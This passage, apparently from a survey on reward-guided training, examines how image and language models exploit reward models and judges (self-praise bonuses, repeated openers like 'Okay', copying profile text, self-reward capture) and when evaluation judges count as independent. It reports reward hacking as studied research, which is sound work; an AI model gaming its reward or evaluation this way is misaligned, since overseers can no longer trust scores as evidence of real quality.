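| None | 0.58 | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.92 | 0.57 | 22.05 | 8.32 |
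| The same with a KL penalty | 0.86 | 0.64 | 22.45 | 9.89 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 0.65 | 22.41 | 9.75 |

The second and third rows differ only in the penalty. Adding the penalty lowered text accuracy by 0.06 but turned the losses on all three outside scores into small gains. Someone who saw only the reward column would choose the version without the penalty.

GARDO, He and colleagues' own method, applies the penalty only to the roughly 10% of images that rank much higher under the reward than under Aesthetic Score and ImageReward. It also occasionally updates the reference model and gives extra credit for variety. Because Aesthetic Score and ImageReward help determine which images are penalised, neither is held out for GARDO, and the table omits both.

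The pattern was similar when GenEval served as the reward for 2,000 steps. Standard GRPO raised GenEval from 0.63 to 0.95 and cut HPSv3 from 9.70 to 6.73. Dropping the division and adding a KL penalty gave 0.81 on GenEval and 10.17 on HPSv3. GARDO reached 0.95 on GenEval and avoided most of the drop in HPSv3, though its score of 9.27 was still below the original model's.

### Generators that reward themselves

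Some models can both generate images and answer questions about them, so they can supply their own reward. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, tested this with a model called Scale-RAE. The reward was how strongly the model favoured "yes" when asked whether its output matched the prompt. In some runs the judge was a frozen copy of the model. In others it shared weights with the generator, so each training step changed the judge too.

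With the frozen judge, the score the model gave itself rose in all five runs, but the average of HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward fell. Scores on GenEval and DPG-Bench, which both test prompt-following, fell by 7.6 and 3.0 percentage points. With the shared judge, they fell by 9.4 and 3.9 points.

Chen and Pan separated two causes by repeatedly scoring a fixed set of good and bad outputs during training. The frozen judge had an 81% chance of scoring a good output above a bad one throughout. The shared judge's figure fell to 63%, so training had damaged the judge itself. But the frozen judge also became unreliable on new images, despite its steady accuracy on the fixed set. As the generator moved away from its starting point, the correlation between the frozen judge's scores and those of the three outside scorers on new images fell from 0.76 to 0.18.

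Self-reward doesn't always change GenEval much. In a control run that rewarded the model for how well it removed noise from its own output, the score changed by only 0.2 or 0.3 points, whether or not the judge was frozen.

The failures were hard to see because the images stayed coherent and varied, but some details no longer matched the prompt. For example, a cat faced the viewer instead of the window, and a white truck became a van. Show-o2, a stronger model with a different design, lost 3.6 points on GenEval and 2.9 on DPG-Bench when it trained on its own judgement, even though the judge was frozen after a short warm-up.

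Chen and Pan's remedy mixes the self-reward with outside scores on one output in 16. They compared it with training on the three outside scorers for every output:

| Training reward for Scale-RAE | Change in the three outside scorers | GenEval | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.495 | 76.9 |
| Outside scorers on every output | +1.39 | 0.515 | 77.8 |
| Mostly self-reward, outside scorers on 1 in 16 | +0.34 | 0.602 | 81.3 |

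The outside scorers are part of the reward in both training rows, so they are no longer held out. Using them on every output looks four times as good as the other method by their scores, but it is clearly weaker on the two benchmarks.

### Training a language model on a judge's scores

The reward and outside measures also diverge in language models. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on each of two tasks without checkable answers, counselling and creative writing. The reward model for counselling was trained on psychologists' preferences between replies, and the one for creative writing was trained on people's preferences between stories.

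The reward kept rising in both tasks, but scores on the outside benchmarks rose at first and then fell. The counselling score on MindEval peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, and the writing score on EQ-Bench peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8. By the end, about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic" whatever the prompt. A single reply that opens with "Okay" is harmless, and the reward model scores each reply separately, so it can't penalise the repetition.

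Baldo and colleagues' method, Dynalize, has a second language model read a sample of outputs every five steps and write penalties for repeated tricks that seem to raise the reward. With these penalties, the final benchmark scores were 3.80 and 60.5. Average reward over the last 50 steps was lower than in ordinary training, at 0.92 against 1.00 for counselling and 10.93 against 12.19 for writing. Here too, ranking the methods by reward would put the one with the worse benchmark scores first.

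Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which ones a model has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a known bias to the reward. A language model scored each answer against a rubric, and an answer with a chosen feature got a bonus of 0.5. The features were particular words, a blessing, self-praise and a fixed format. They tested each feature on two datasets, VerInstruct for instruction-following and HealthBench for health questions.

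The 4-billion-parameter model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings. The total reward kept rising while the rubric score without the bonus stalled or fell. In the other two settings, the model never adopted the feature, perhaps because it rarely produced it to begin with.

The damage depended on which feature earned a bonus. Training without a bonus raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. The score rose only to 44.4 with a bonus for particular words and to 43.2 with a bonus for blessings, and it fell to 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise. Exploiting a reward can therefore cancel part of a real gain or leave the model worse than before training.

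Some outside judges also failed to detect the problem. The model that learned self-praise on VerInstruct fell from 31.7 to 23.7 on a strict instruction-following test. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, its score rose slightly, from 10.3 before training to 10.5, while training without the bonus lowered the score to 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge rewards the same tricks.

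### The job-search study

In *Designing Reward Signals for Portable Query Generation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) at LinkedIn trained a small language model to turn a member's profile into a short job-search query. A good query keeps the person's role and skills but leaves out details such as their current employer. Qwen3-8B graded the queries during training. To guard against an inflated result, they also had Llama-3.3-70B, a model from a different family, grade the output under a stricter rubric.

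They compared four reinforcement learning algorithms. They also tried GRPO with a simple rule that gives the lowest reward to any query that copies six words in a row, or a date range, from the profile. These are the changes from the model before reinforcement learning:

| Training method | Change under the training judge | Change under the outside judge |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with the copying rule | +0.27 | +0.11 |
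| REINFORCE++ | +0.24 | +0.11 |
| RLOO | +0.24 | +0.09 |
| PPO | +0.11 | +0.02 |
| GRPO | +0.09 | −0.04 |

The best method gained 2.4 times as much under the training judge as under the outside judge. Plain GRPO improved under the training judge and got slightly worse under the outside one. Liu and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.03 under the outside judge as ties, so PPO's gain counts as a tie and plain GRPO's loss is just outside that margin.

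The ratio of 2.4 may not reflect the change of judge alone, because the rubric changed too. The outside judge's rubric adds penalties for overgeneralising and for refusing to suggest a query when the profile contains enough information. Liu and colleagues report similar behaviour when Llama used the training rubric, but give no numbers. The original model also started higher under the outside judge, at 0.595 compared with 0.282 under the training judge. If both scales stop at 1, the best method closed 27% of the remaining gap under the outside judge and 37% under the training judge, a ratio of 1.4.

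### Length as an earlier example

Wang and colleagues list judges' preference for long answers among the biases that earlier rubric-based training exploited. A length-controlled win rate corrects for this by estimating how often one method would beat another if their answers were equally long.

Outputs can also grow longer because a model is exploiting the score in some other way. Liu and colleagues trained one model with an earlier rubric that didn't penalise copying, and its average query grew from 14 characters to 106 as it copied text from the profile. Both of the newer judges rated these queries far below the original model's. The length correction removes only the effect of length, so a model that opens most replies with "Okay" would keep any advantage this gave it.

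### Rankings that survived a change of judge

Several studies changed the judge and found that the same method still won. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) searched for better instructions for a language model, using Llama-3.3-70B to compare the resulting answers. The same model had also done the final scoring on MS MARCO, a question-answering dataset, so the result could have been circular.

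To check, they took 10 prompts found by their method, PDO, and 10 found by an earlier method, SPO. They kept the answers fixed and had four other models score them from 1 to 5 against reference answers.

| Judge | PDO | SPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (original) | 4.68 | 4.50 | 0.18 |
| Mistral Large | 4.61 | 4.49 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 4.60 | 4.41 | 0.19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.45 | 4.25 | 0.20 |
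| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 4.58 | 4.49 | 0.09 |

PDO led under all five judges, and its lead grew slightly with two of the new ones. The reference answers probably helped, because a judge that has the right answer can rely less on style. Ten volunteers also compared 20 pairs of answers that Llama had scored differently, and on average 87% of them agreed with Llama's preference. That is encouraging, but 20 pairs is a small sample, and Wu and colleagues left out pairs that Llama had scored equally.

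In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model for writing and roleplay. They used Qwen3.5-27B as the judge during training and three other models for the final scoring. Every five steps, a language model can revise the whole reward system, including the criteria, the scoring method and how the scores are combined. EvoRS keeps a revision only if the new system does better on recent answers.

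EvoRS held up under new judges, coming first in both tasks with all three final judges. On writing, all five training methods that Li and colleagues compared raised the original model's average from 54.9, EvoRS to 57.0 and the others to between 56.2 and 56.5. On roleplay, EvoRS raised the average from 60.9 to 65.7, but the other four methods lowered it to between 58.6 and 60.0, contrary to the usual assumption that training on a rubric helps. Two of those four methods each improved two of the benchmark's four roleplay qualities and lowered the other two, much like the image models that Hong and colleagues trained.

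*ActReview* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar check for a model that writes peer reviews with suggested revisions. The model was trained on rubrics written by GPT-5.4, and its results were robust across independent judges. Human evaluators agreed that its suggestions were more useful for revising a paper, but found that it still had problems with technical accuracy.

### What separates the gains that transfer

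These studies use different models, rewards and judges, so comparisons within a single study are the best guide to what makes a gain hold. A counting experiment by He and colleagues shows that a narrow reward can teach a real skill. They trained an image model on prompts for one to nine objects and tested it on ten and eleven. The original model produced the right number 1% of the time for both. GRPO without a KL penalty, the kind of training that had spoiled the images in the text experiment, reached 28% for ten objects and 15% for eleven. GARDO reached 38% and 18%. Whether a gain transfers therefore depends on whether the outside test measures the skill that was rewarded or a quality that the reward leaves out.

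The reward also has to be accurate on the task. Wu and colleagues measured this on reasoning problems with known answers. When two prompts led to different answers on a geometry task, the Llama judge picked the correct one only 59% of the time. PDO's final prompts reached 59.8% accuracy on that task, against 65.0% for SPO. On a task about spotting lies, where the judge was right 85% of the time, PDO reached 94.2% and the best competing method 86.1%. Replacing Llama with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, while keeping the task and search method the same, raised the judge's accuracy on geometry to 87% and let PDO overtake SPO.

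More training can also undo a gain that had transferred to other scores. When He and colleagues extended GARDO's text training from 600 to 1,400 steps, text accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96, but GenEval fell from 0.65 to 0.60 and HPSv3 from 9.75 to 9.51. No fixed number of steps is safe for every reward. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the model began to exploit the bonus anywhere between step 68 and step 478. This happened sooner when the feature that earned the bonus already tended to appear in good answers, because training on real quality then reinforced that feature too.

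Methods that optimise the same reward in similar ways often rank in the same order under a different judge. In the job-search study, the trained models kept almost the same order under both judges, and the main change was that the original model moved ahead of plain GRPO. The order is much less reliable when one method deliberately restrains optimisation, as with a KL penalty or Dynalize's penalties, because the restraint lowers the optimised reward even when it improves the outputs. The optimised reward is therefore a poor measure of whether the restraint helped, or whether a trained model is better than the original.

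## When is a judge independent enough to count as held out?

A judge that played no part in training or selection may still not be independent. It can make most of the same mistakes as the optimised reward because both learned from the same people's choices or process images with the same network. In the normal model of selection, these shared errors inflate the judge's reported gain by a factor of 1 + c, even if nobody trained against that judge.

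Independence therefore comes in degrees. This is a rough order, from least to most independent:

| Relation to the optimised reward | Example | Errors the two are likely to share |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | Select images with ImageReward and report ImageReward | All of them |
| Same training labels | Train on Pick-a-Pic choices and score with PickScore | The tastes and mistakes of one group of annotators |
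| Same backbone | Select with PickScore and score with HPSv2, both versions of CLIP | Details that CLIP represents badly |
| Same model family | Train on GPT-4o's answers and judge with GPT-4 Turbo | A liking for one style of writing |
| Unrelated automatic judge | Select with ImageReward and grade with Gemini | Habits common to many models, such as favouring long answers |
| Human raters | Ask people to compare the outputs | Whatever misled the people who labelled the reward's training data |

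Even human raters aren't fully independent of a reward model trained on human choices. If the original annotators chose quickly and liked bright colours, new raters who also choose quickly may like bright colours too.

### Shared training labels

Researchers who train generators on the Pick-a-Pic dataset often evaluate them with PickScore, which was trained on the same dataset. For example, in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic v2, which has about 900,000 pairs of images ranked by people. They generated images for the dataset's test prompts and scored them with PickScore and four other scorers. PickScore passes the usual test for a held-out judge because they did not optimise it, but both PickScore and the generator were trained on the preferences of Pick-a-Pic users.

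Kang and colleagues improve on Diffusion-DPO, the version of DPO for diffusion models. They let the reference model move during training and give more weight to early denoising steps. These are the win rates against the original Stable Diffusion 1.5, in per cent:

| Scorer | Diffusion-DPO | With the changes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 80.4 | 90.0 | 9.6 |
| HPSv2 | 72.0 | 83.8 | 11.8 |
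| CLIPScore | 61.0 | 64.6 | 3.6 |
| Aesthetic Score | 64.4 | 78.0 | 13.7 |
| ImageReward | 69.2 | 77.8 | 8.6 |

The paper shows that Diffusion-DPO and PickScore share labels, but not that this measurably inflates Diffusion-DPO's win rate. Diffusion-DPO does best under PickScore, as one would expect if the shared labels inflated its win rate. The other results fit that explanation less well. The changes add more under HPSv2 and Aesthetic Score than under PickScore, and simple fine-tuning on the winning images from the same dataset reached 84.2% under HPSv2 but only 80.0% under PickScore.

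The overlap matters less when comparing the fine-tuned models here with each other. They all learned from Pick-a-Pic, so they all stand to benefit, although a model that fits the labels more closely could benefit more. Comparing them with the original model, or with one trained on a different dataset, is less fair.

A less obvious case is *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, by Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026). They built a reward model from an image generator so that it could score compressed images without decoding them into pixels. They trained it on about 800,000 comparisons from HPDv3, a human preference dataset. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to increase this reward, and tracked PickScore as a held-out "golden" metric that stands in for true quality.

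The fine-tuning prompts came from Pick-a-Pic, so the documented overlap with PickScore is in the prompts, not the labels. PickScore may be more accurate on the kind of request it was trained on, but the result is then weaker evidence about other kinds. Shared labels would be a more serious problem. The different dataset names don't rule them out, because a new dataset can include comparisons from an older one.

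PickScore has no accuracy advantage over the reward it checks, although calling it "golden" also suggests one. Gao and colleagues' gold model does have that advantage. On four test sets, Liu and colleagues measured how often each scorer picked the image people preferred. PickScore averaged 69.5% and their own reward averaged 71.5%, with each ahead on two.

PickScore was still useful because it rose with the reward early in training but stalled or fell in long runs. Images from step 780 of a reinforcement learning run had two obvious faults: they included unrequested people, and they drifted toward an anime or illustrated style unless the prompt asked for realism. Liu and colleagues noticed that their reward tended to give higher scores to images with people. A KL penalty and tighter limits on each update delayed these problems.

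A related judge is more informative when its score falls than when it rises. Errors it shares with the reward push its score up along with the reward, so a fall usually means that the images have got worse. A rise could come from better images or from the shared errors.

### Shared tastes among image scorers

Scorers with different training labels can still agree for bad reasons. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Follow-Your-Preference*, tested for this in inpainting, where a model fills in a masked part of an image. They generated 16 candidates for each masked image and had a scorer pick the best and the worst, which became a training pair for DPO. They repeated this with nine scorers, keeping the training settings the same. GPT-4, which took no part in picking the pairs, then graded the results out of 100.

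These results are for BrushNet, one of the two inpainting models tested, on the BrushBench test set. The ensemble ranks the candidates with each of the nine scorers and averages the ranks.

| Scorer that picked the pairs | HPSv2 | HPSv3 | PickScore | GPT-4 grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no training) | 27.51 | 5.75 | 22.13 | 79.4 |
| HPSv2 | 27.82 | 5.98 | 22.14 | 79.9 |
| PickScore | 27.32 | 5.75 | 22.25 | 82.7 |
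| Ensemble | 27.80 | 6.07 | 22.23 | 82.2 |

Seven of the nine scorers were not used to train either the HPSv2 model or the PickScore model. Five of those seven favour the HPSv2 model, but GPT-4 favours the PickScore model by 2.8 points. If GPT-4's judgement is correct, a majority vote among the seven held-out scorers picks the wrong model.

Shen and colleagues suspect that HPSv2 and many of the other scorers share biases. Their results fit this idea. As they trained on more pairs picked by HPSv2, the public scorers continued to show gains, but GPT-4's grade dropped sharply in the later stages.

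GPT-4 may instead be the one making the mistake. In *Follow-Your-Preference++*, a longer version of the study, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared the judges with volunteers on 500 pairs of inpainted images. GPT-4 agreed with people 86% of the time, HPSv2 82%, PickScore and Aesthetic Score 80%, and ImageReward 77%. This supports relying more on GPT-4, but its four-point lead over HPSv2 isn't enough to settle every disagreement between them.

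The scorers don't all reward the same visual style, however. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the brightness, composition and colour of the trained models' outputs. For BrushNet, the model trained with HPSv2 scored 79.2, 83.0 and 81.3, and the one trained with PickScore scored 73.5, 75.0 and 70.6. HPSv2 pushes images toward bright light, busy scenes and vivid colours, while PickScore pushes them toward dimmer light, simpler scenes and more muted colours. For FLUX.1 Fill, the other inpainting model, the differences were in the same direction but all below 1.2 points.

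HPSv2 and PickScore disagreed in this case, although both have a CLIP backbone. HPSv3 has a different backbone but agreed with HPSv2. This suggests that the training labels matter more than the backbone, though it is only one comparison.

To find the source of the scorers' biases, Yuan and colleagues sampled 1,000 pairs from each scorer's training data and had GPT-4 rate the images that people had preferred and rejected. In HPSv2's data, the preferred images scored higher on brightness by 1.4 points, on composition by 3.6 and on colour by 4.1. In PickScore's data, the differences were 0.0, 0.2 and −0.2. These results explain HPSv2's bias well but PickScore's less well, because training on the choices of annotators who didn't care about brightness wouldn't make a scorer rate dim images higher.

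The same bias can help one generator and harm another. BrushNet makes vivid images, and HPSv2 made their colours unnatural. FLUX.1 Fill makes plainer images, and on BrushBench GPT-4 graded the model that used HPSv2 above the one that used PickScore, 84.7 to 84.2. A judge that worked well for one base model may therefore need to be checked again for another.

Averaging several scorers into an ensemble helped somewhat. Shen and colleagues report that the ensemble came first or second in 11 of 12 evaluations by public scorers on BrushNet and 7 of 12 on FLUX.1 Fill. All of those scorers had been used to pick its training pairs, so only GPT-4 was held out. When GPT-4 was the judge, the ensemble came second in three of four tests and never first. The ensemble is useful because it gets close to the best single scorer without researchers having to know beforehand which one that is.

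Averaging scorers can cancel opposite biases, such as those of HPSv2 and PickScore, but it keeps any bias that all the scorers share. In the later study, Yuan and colleagues found that their ensemble still led to reward hacking. They tried a calibrated version, CaEN, which measures the share of other candidates that each image beats under each scorer. Training then aims for a large gap between two images only if the scorers, taken together, ranked them far apart. For FLUX.1 Fill, CaEN raised GPT-4's grade from 87.6 to 88.5, while the HPSv2 score fell slightly. For BrushNet, the grade rose from 83.1 to 83.7, which is less than the spread between repeated evaluations of the same model.

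Calibration didn't remove the shared biases either. Yuan and colleagues found that CaEN amplified them, so they gave more weight to CLIPScore and Perception, a general image-and-text model. Dropping the weakest scorer, VQAScore, from the original ensemble worked about as well as calibration for BrushNet (a GPT-4 grade of 83.7) and slightly better for FLUX.1 Fill (89.0).

### Related language models

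Language models often write the training data for other models and then judge those models' outputs. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model trained this way (a student) benefits when its judge is related to the model that wrote its training data. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students' outputs against each other.

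Take two students, one taught by GPT-4o and one by Gemini. Let a be the share of comparisons that GPT-4o awards to its own student, and d the share that Gemini awards to its own. If the two judges agreed perfectly about the students, a + d would equal 1. For each student, the preference leakage score takes the win rate from its own teacher and expresses the excess over the two judges' average as a percentage of that average. The final score is the mean for the two students. If ties count as half a win, this simplifies to

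(a + d − 1) / (1 − (a − d)²).

If each judge gives its own student a 62% win rate, GPT-4o's student wins 62% of the time under GPT-4o and 38% under Gemini, and the score is 24%. The score therefore measures a disagreement to which both judges may contribute, not the number of points that one judge adds. It is also larger when one student wins much more often than the other under both judges. If one judge gives its own student 90% and the other gives its own 30%, the judges differ by only 20 points, but the score is 31%.

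Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data:

| Relation between data writer and judge | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had learned from the judge's answers to the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Writer had learned from the judge's answers to different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
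| Same family but a different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

The second and third rows show that the bias can pass through an intermediate model almost in full. This indirect influence is hard to check for because developers rarely disclose which models' text they trained on.

The low figure in the last row may reflect noisier judgements as well as distance. The judges in that row, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, are older and weaker models. Noisier judgements would lower the score, because a judge that guessed at random would show no leakage by this measure.

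All these figures come from Mistral-7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini. When Li and colleagues paired GPT-4o with Llama 3.3 instead, the score was −0.1%, and 1.7% with a second student model. The pairs that included Gemini scored between 16.4% and 27.9%. GPT-4o and Llama may have little bias toward their own students, or they may favor the same kind of answer and so overrate both students without disagreeing. Replacing one with the other would be a poor test of independence, even though different companies made them.

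The way the student learned made a large difference. Fine-tuning on a model's answers gave the 23.6%, DPO on its choices between two answers gave 5.2%, and putting a few of its answers in the prompt gave −2.7%. DPO is the closest of the three to reward-guided training, and its lower figure suggests that learning from a judge's choices leaks less than copying its text. Harder optimisation against the same judge could still exploit more of its biases, so 5.2% is not an upper limit.

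Much of the leakage seems to come from style. The judges did no better than guessing when asked to recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier could tell three students apart 82% of the time. Rewriting the answers in a neutral style cut the leakage score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%. Bias was smallest on mathematics questions, which have definite answers, and larger on writing and programming.

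Models from one family can favour each other even if neither taught the other. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Judges Matters* with the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families. On 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgements. No judge scored its own answers.

A natural measure would be how much more often a judge picks its own family than the other families. But a good family deserves to win more often, and this measure can't separate quality from bias. Awuni and colleagues instead keep the candidate the same and change the judge:

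support from the judge in its own family − average support from the other judges.

The two measures give very different estimates of bias. Qwen's answers were the strongest overall and Yi's the weakest. The Qwen judge favours its own family by 16.0 points on the natural measure, while the Yi judge shows almost no bias, at −0.4. Both favour their own family by 7.6 points on the corrected measure. Qwen's answers get 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other judges, while Yi's get 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others.

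The bias averaged 6.7 points over the four families (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4), ranging from 3.4 for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. With only two families, the corrected measure would equal a + d − 1, the numerator of the preference leakage formula. The 6.7 points for a shared family and Li and colleagues' 8.9% for a shared series are therefore on roughly the same scale, although the experiments differ in other ways.

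Hidden differences in quality don't seem to explain the bias. Two human annotators agreed on a verdict for 248 of the comparisons, and when Awuni and colleagues controlled for that verdict, the estimate barely changed. Familiarity is a more likely explanation, because judges assigned about twice the probability per token to text from their own family. Controlling for this cut the estimated effect by 61%, but that doesn't prove that familiarity causes the bias.

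A bias of this size can change rankings. It is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a public leaderboard, where the median gap is 1.09 points. The leaderboard measures something different, so this is only a guide to scale. More directly, replacing a panel of all four families with a judge from the same family as one of the two candidates changed 18.5% of the outcomes.

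### Independence is not validity

A judge can be unrelated to the reward and still be wrong. GenEval relies mainly on an object detector, so it is fairly independent of the preference scorers. But its agreement with human annotators was measured on images from 2023 generators, and a fixed judge can agree less with people as the images change.

Part of this drift is arithmetic. As a generator improves, a checker's mistakes make up a larger share of the failures it reports, even if its accuracy on correct images stays the same. Suppose a checker catches every wrong image but also fails 5% of the correct ones. If a generator gets 60% of its images right, the checker fails 43% of the images, and 7% of those failures are the checker's mistakes. If a better generator gets 99% right, the checker fails about 6%, and 83% of those failures are the checker's mistakes.

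In *EPIC*, GPT-5.5 rechecked the images that GenEval had failed and passed 84% of them, which roughly fits this pattern. GPT-5.5 makes mistakes too, and rechecking failures alone can only raise a score, so a fair audit would also recheck a sample of the passes. Still, if GPT-5.5 was right about even half of the images it passed, GenEval can't rank strong generators by their last few points. A method that keeps improving its GenEval score in this range may just be learning to draw objects that the detector recognises easily.

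Harder prompts restore some room for improvement. GenEval2 has 800 prompts with varying numbers of requirements and scores each requirement separately. According to *EPIC*, the generator FLUX.2-Klein-9B scores 79% on single requirements but only 34% on a stricter measure that depends on meeting all of a prompt's requirements.

Preference scorers also become outdated. Liu and colleagues tested several on HPDv2, the dataset behind HPSv2, and on the newer HPDv3. PickScore's accuracy at identifying the preferred image fell from 79.4% on the older pairs to 65.7% on the newer ones. ImageReward fell from 74.0% to 58.7% and HPSv2 from 82.6% to 64.7%. The newer pairs are probably harder in general, since HPSv3, which was built for the newer data, also fell, from 85.4% to 76.0%. But the older scorers fell further, so PickScore may miss improvements in strong models that people would notice.

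A flat PickScore doesn't prove that the scorer has reached its limit. When Shen and colleagues trained FLUX.1 Fill on pairs picked by PickScore, its PickScore rose only from 22.33 to 22.34 because the training had changed the model very little. With better training settings and pairs from the ensemble, its PickScore rose to 22.58, and GPT-4's grade rose from 83.9 to 87.6.

### Noisy judges hide real gains

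Choosing the most unrelated judge available has its own risk. Suppose method A is truly better than method B on a share w of prompts, and the judge is right with probability p on each, with no bias toward either method. The judge then reports a win rate of

0.5 + (2p − 1)(w − 0.5).

If method A is really better than method B on 60% of prompts, a judge that is right 86% of the time picks A on about 57% of them, and a judge that is right 65% of the time picks A on 53%. The smaller gap takes more prompts to distinguish from chance. The number needed grows with 1/(2p − 1)², where p is the judge's accuracy, so the first judge needs about twice as many prompts as a perfect judge and the second about 11 times as many. With a typical test set, the second judge would often show no clear difference, and a real gain would look like one that failed to transfer.

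The order of the answers can also affect a judge's verdict. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, 55.4% of the verdicts changed when the two answers swapped places. Random mistakes alone can't explain this, because a judge that follows a stable preference with probability p each time would give different verdicts with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. The Gemma judge changed its verdict on 78.8% of pairs, so it must often have chosen by position.

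Judging each pair in both orders and counting a changed verdict as a tie removes the advantage of coming first, but it also discards any real preference on those pairs. Among pairs where the verdict stayed the same, the same-family bias was 21.1 points, compared with 6.7 across all pairs. The higher figure isn't a corrected estimate, because steadier judges contribute more of those pairs. Still, counting changed verdicts as ties could similarly shrink a real difference in quality between two methods.

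Because extra prompts reduce only random noise, a moderately accurate, unrelated judge is often better than a more accurate one trained on the same labels as the reward model, provided the test set is large enough. Researchers can check a judge's accuracy beforehand on pairs where the better output is known, such as the pairs of clean and damaged images that showed which scorers miss artifacts. If the judge can't tell those apart, its failure to find a gain is very weak evidence that there is none.

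## What does equal compute mean?

Almost every reward-guided method scores higher with more compute, so a higher score is weak evidence of a better method unless the methods compared used about the same amount. Papers measure compute in at least six units, and two methods that are equal in one unit can differ widely in another.

| Unit | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| NFE | Passes through the generator network | Reward calls, decoding to pixels, backward passes |
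| Compute multiplier | Generator steps, relative to one ordinary sample | The same things as NFE |
| NRE | Calls to the reward model | Generator passes, and how long each call takes |
| FLOPs | Arithmetic operations | Moving data, idle hardware |
| Wall-clock time | Seconds from prompt to result | How many machines were running |
| Peak memory | The most GPU memory in use at once | How long the method needs it |

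### Counting generator passes

The usual unit of compute for image generators is the number of function evaluations (NFE), which counts passes through the generator. In *Leveraging Inference-Time Compute for Diffusion Models via Global Scheduling of Denoising Trajectories*, an ordinary sample takes T passes and the method gets a total budget of B, which leaves B − T passes for searching. The paper treats generator passes as most of the compute. That is reasonable in its experiments, where the scores include an image's average brightness and compressed size, which take almost no time to compute. It is less reasonable when the scorer is a large neural network.

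The compute multiplier has the same weakness. Three of the methods in *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* have a multiplier of 4 on models with 64 denoising steps. Best-of-4 and Feynman-Kac steering each run four candidates to the end. DSearch, a tree search, starts with eight candidates and cuts them to four after 16 steps and two after 32, which takes

8 × 16 + 4 × 16 + 2 × 32 = 256 = 4 × 64 steps.

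Best-of-4 makes no reward calls until its images are finished. DSearch makes 12 during generation if it scores every candidate before each cut, and Feynman-Kac steering makes 16 because it resamples its four candidates four times. The multiplier doesn't include these calls.

Generator passes can also differ in cost. Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, used Infinity, a model that builds an image in 13 passes, from coarse to fine. Their beam search keeps three partial images and tries five continuations of each at every scale. It completes all 15 so that the reward model can score them, which makes 195 complete images over the 13 scales. Candidates share their earlier passes, so those in the first round need 13 passes each, those in the second need 12, and so on:

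15 × (13 + 12 + … + 1) = 1,365 passes.

Drawing 195 images independently takes 195 × 13 = 2,535 passes, so beam search saves 46% of the NFE. It must save less than 46% of the arithmetic, because the shared passes are the coarse ones, which produce the fewest tokens. All 195 images still need the last pass, which takes the most compute. Riise and colleagues warn that NFE isn't directly comparable between autoregressive and diffusion models.

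Diffusion models have similar complications. *Flash-BoN* makes drafts by skipping some of the network's layers and estimating the output of others from earlier steps, so a draft pass takes less compute than a full one. A step can also take more than one pass, since Heun's method, a common sampler, runs the network twice per step.

### Counting reward calls

In *Spectral Evolution Search*, Ye, Duan and colleagues (2026) set their budget in NRE instead. Their method searches for good starting noise by changing only its broad, low-frequency patterns. They argue that NFE mixes up the number of candidates a method tries with the compute needed to evaluate each one, while NRE measures only the number of candidates.

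Each method finishes denoising every candidate before scoring it, which makes the count comparable between methods. One NRE means one complete image and one reward call, and every method gets 200. For example, best-of-N draws 200 images, while sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) scores 8 candidates at each of 25 steps.

This rule avoids the errors that come from scoring a guess at a half-made image. But it also removes the main compute saving of methods like SMC, which normally score that guess because it takes no extra denoising. Eight candidates run normally for 50 steps would need 400 generator passes, while best-of-200 needs 10,000, yet both would count as 200 NRE.

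Ye and colleagues tested a shortcut that raises the same problem. During the search, they scored images from a rough 4-step sampler instead of the 50-step one. This cut the running time by about 85% without changing the NRE. They acknowledge that NRE may not translate directly into waiting time.

Yeh, Lee and Chen (2024), in *Training-Free Diffusion Model Alignment with Sampling Demons*, measured how much the cost of a single reward query can vary. At each denoising step, their method tries several random noises, estimates the reward that each would lead to, and blends the noises accordingly. Estimating the reward means completing the image first, and they compared three ways to do it:

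| How the image is completed | Time per reward query | Typical error in the reward estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 1.94 s | 0.30 |
| 4 steps | 0.41 s | 0.34 |
| 1 step, with a specially trained model | 0.18 s | 0.40 |

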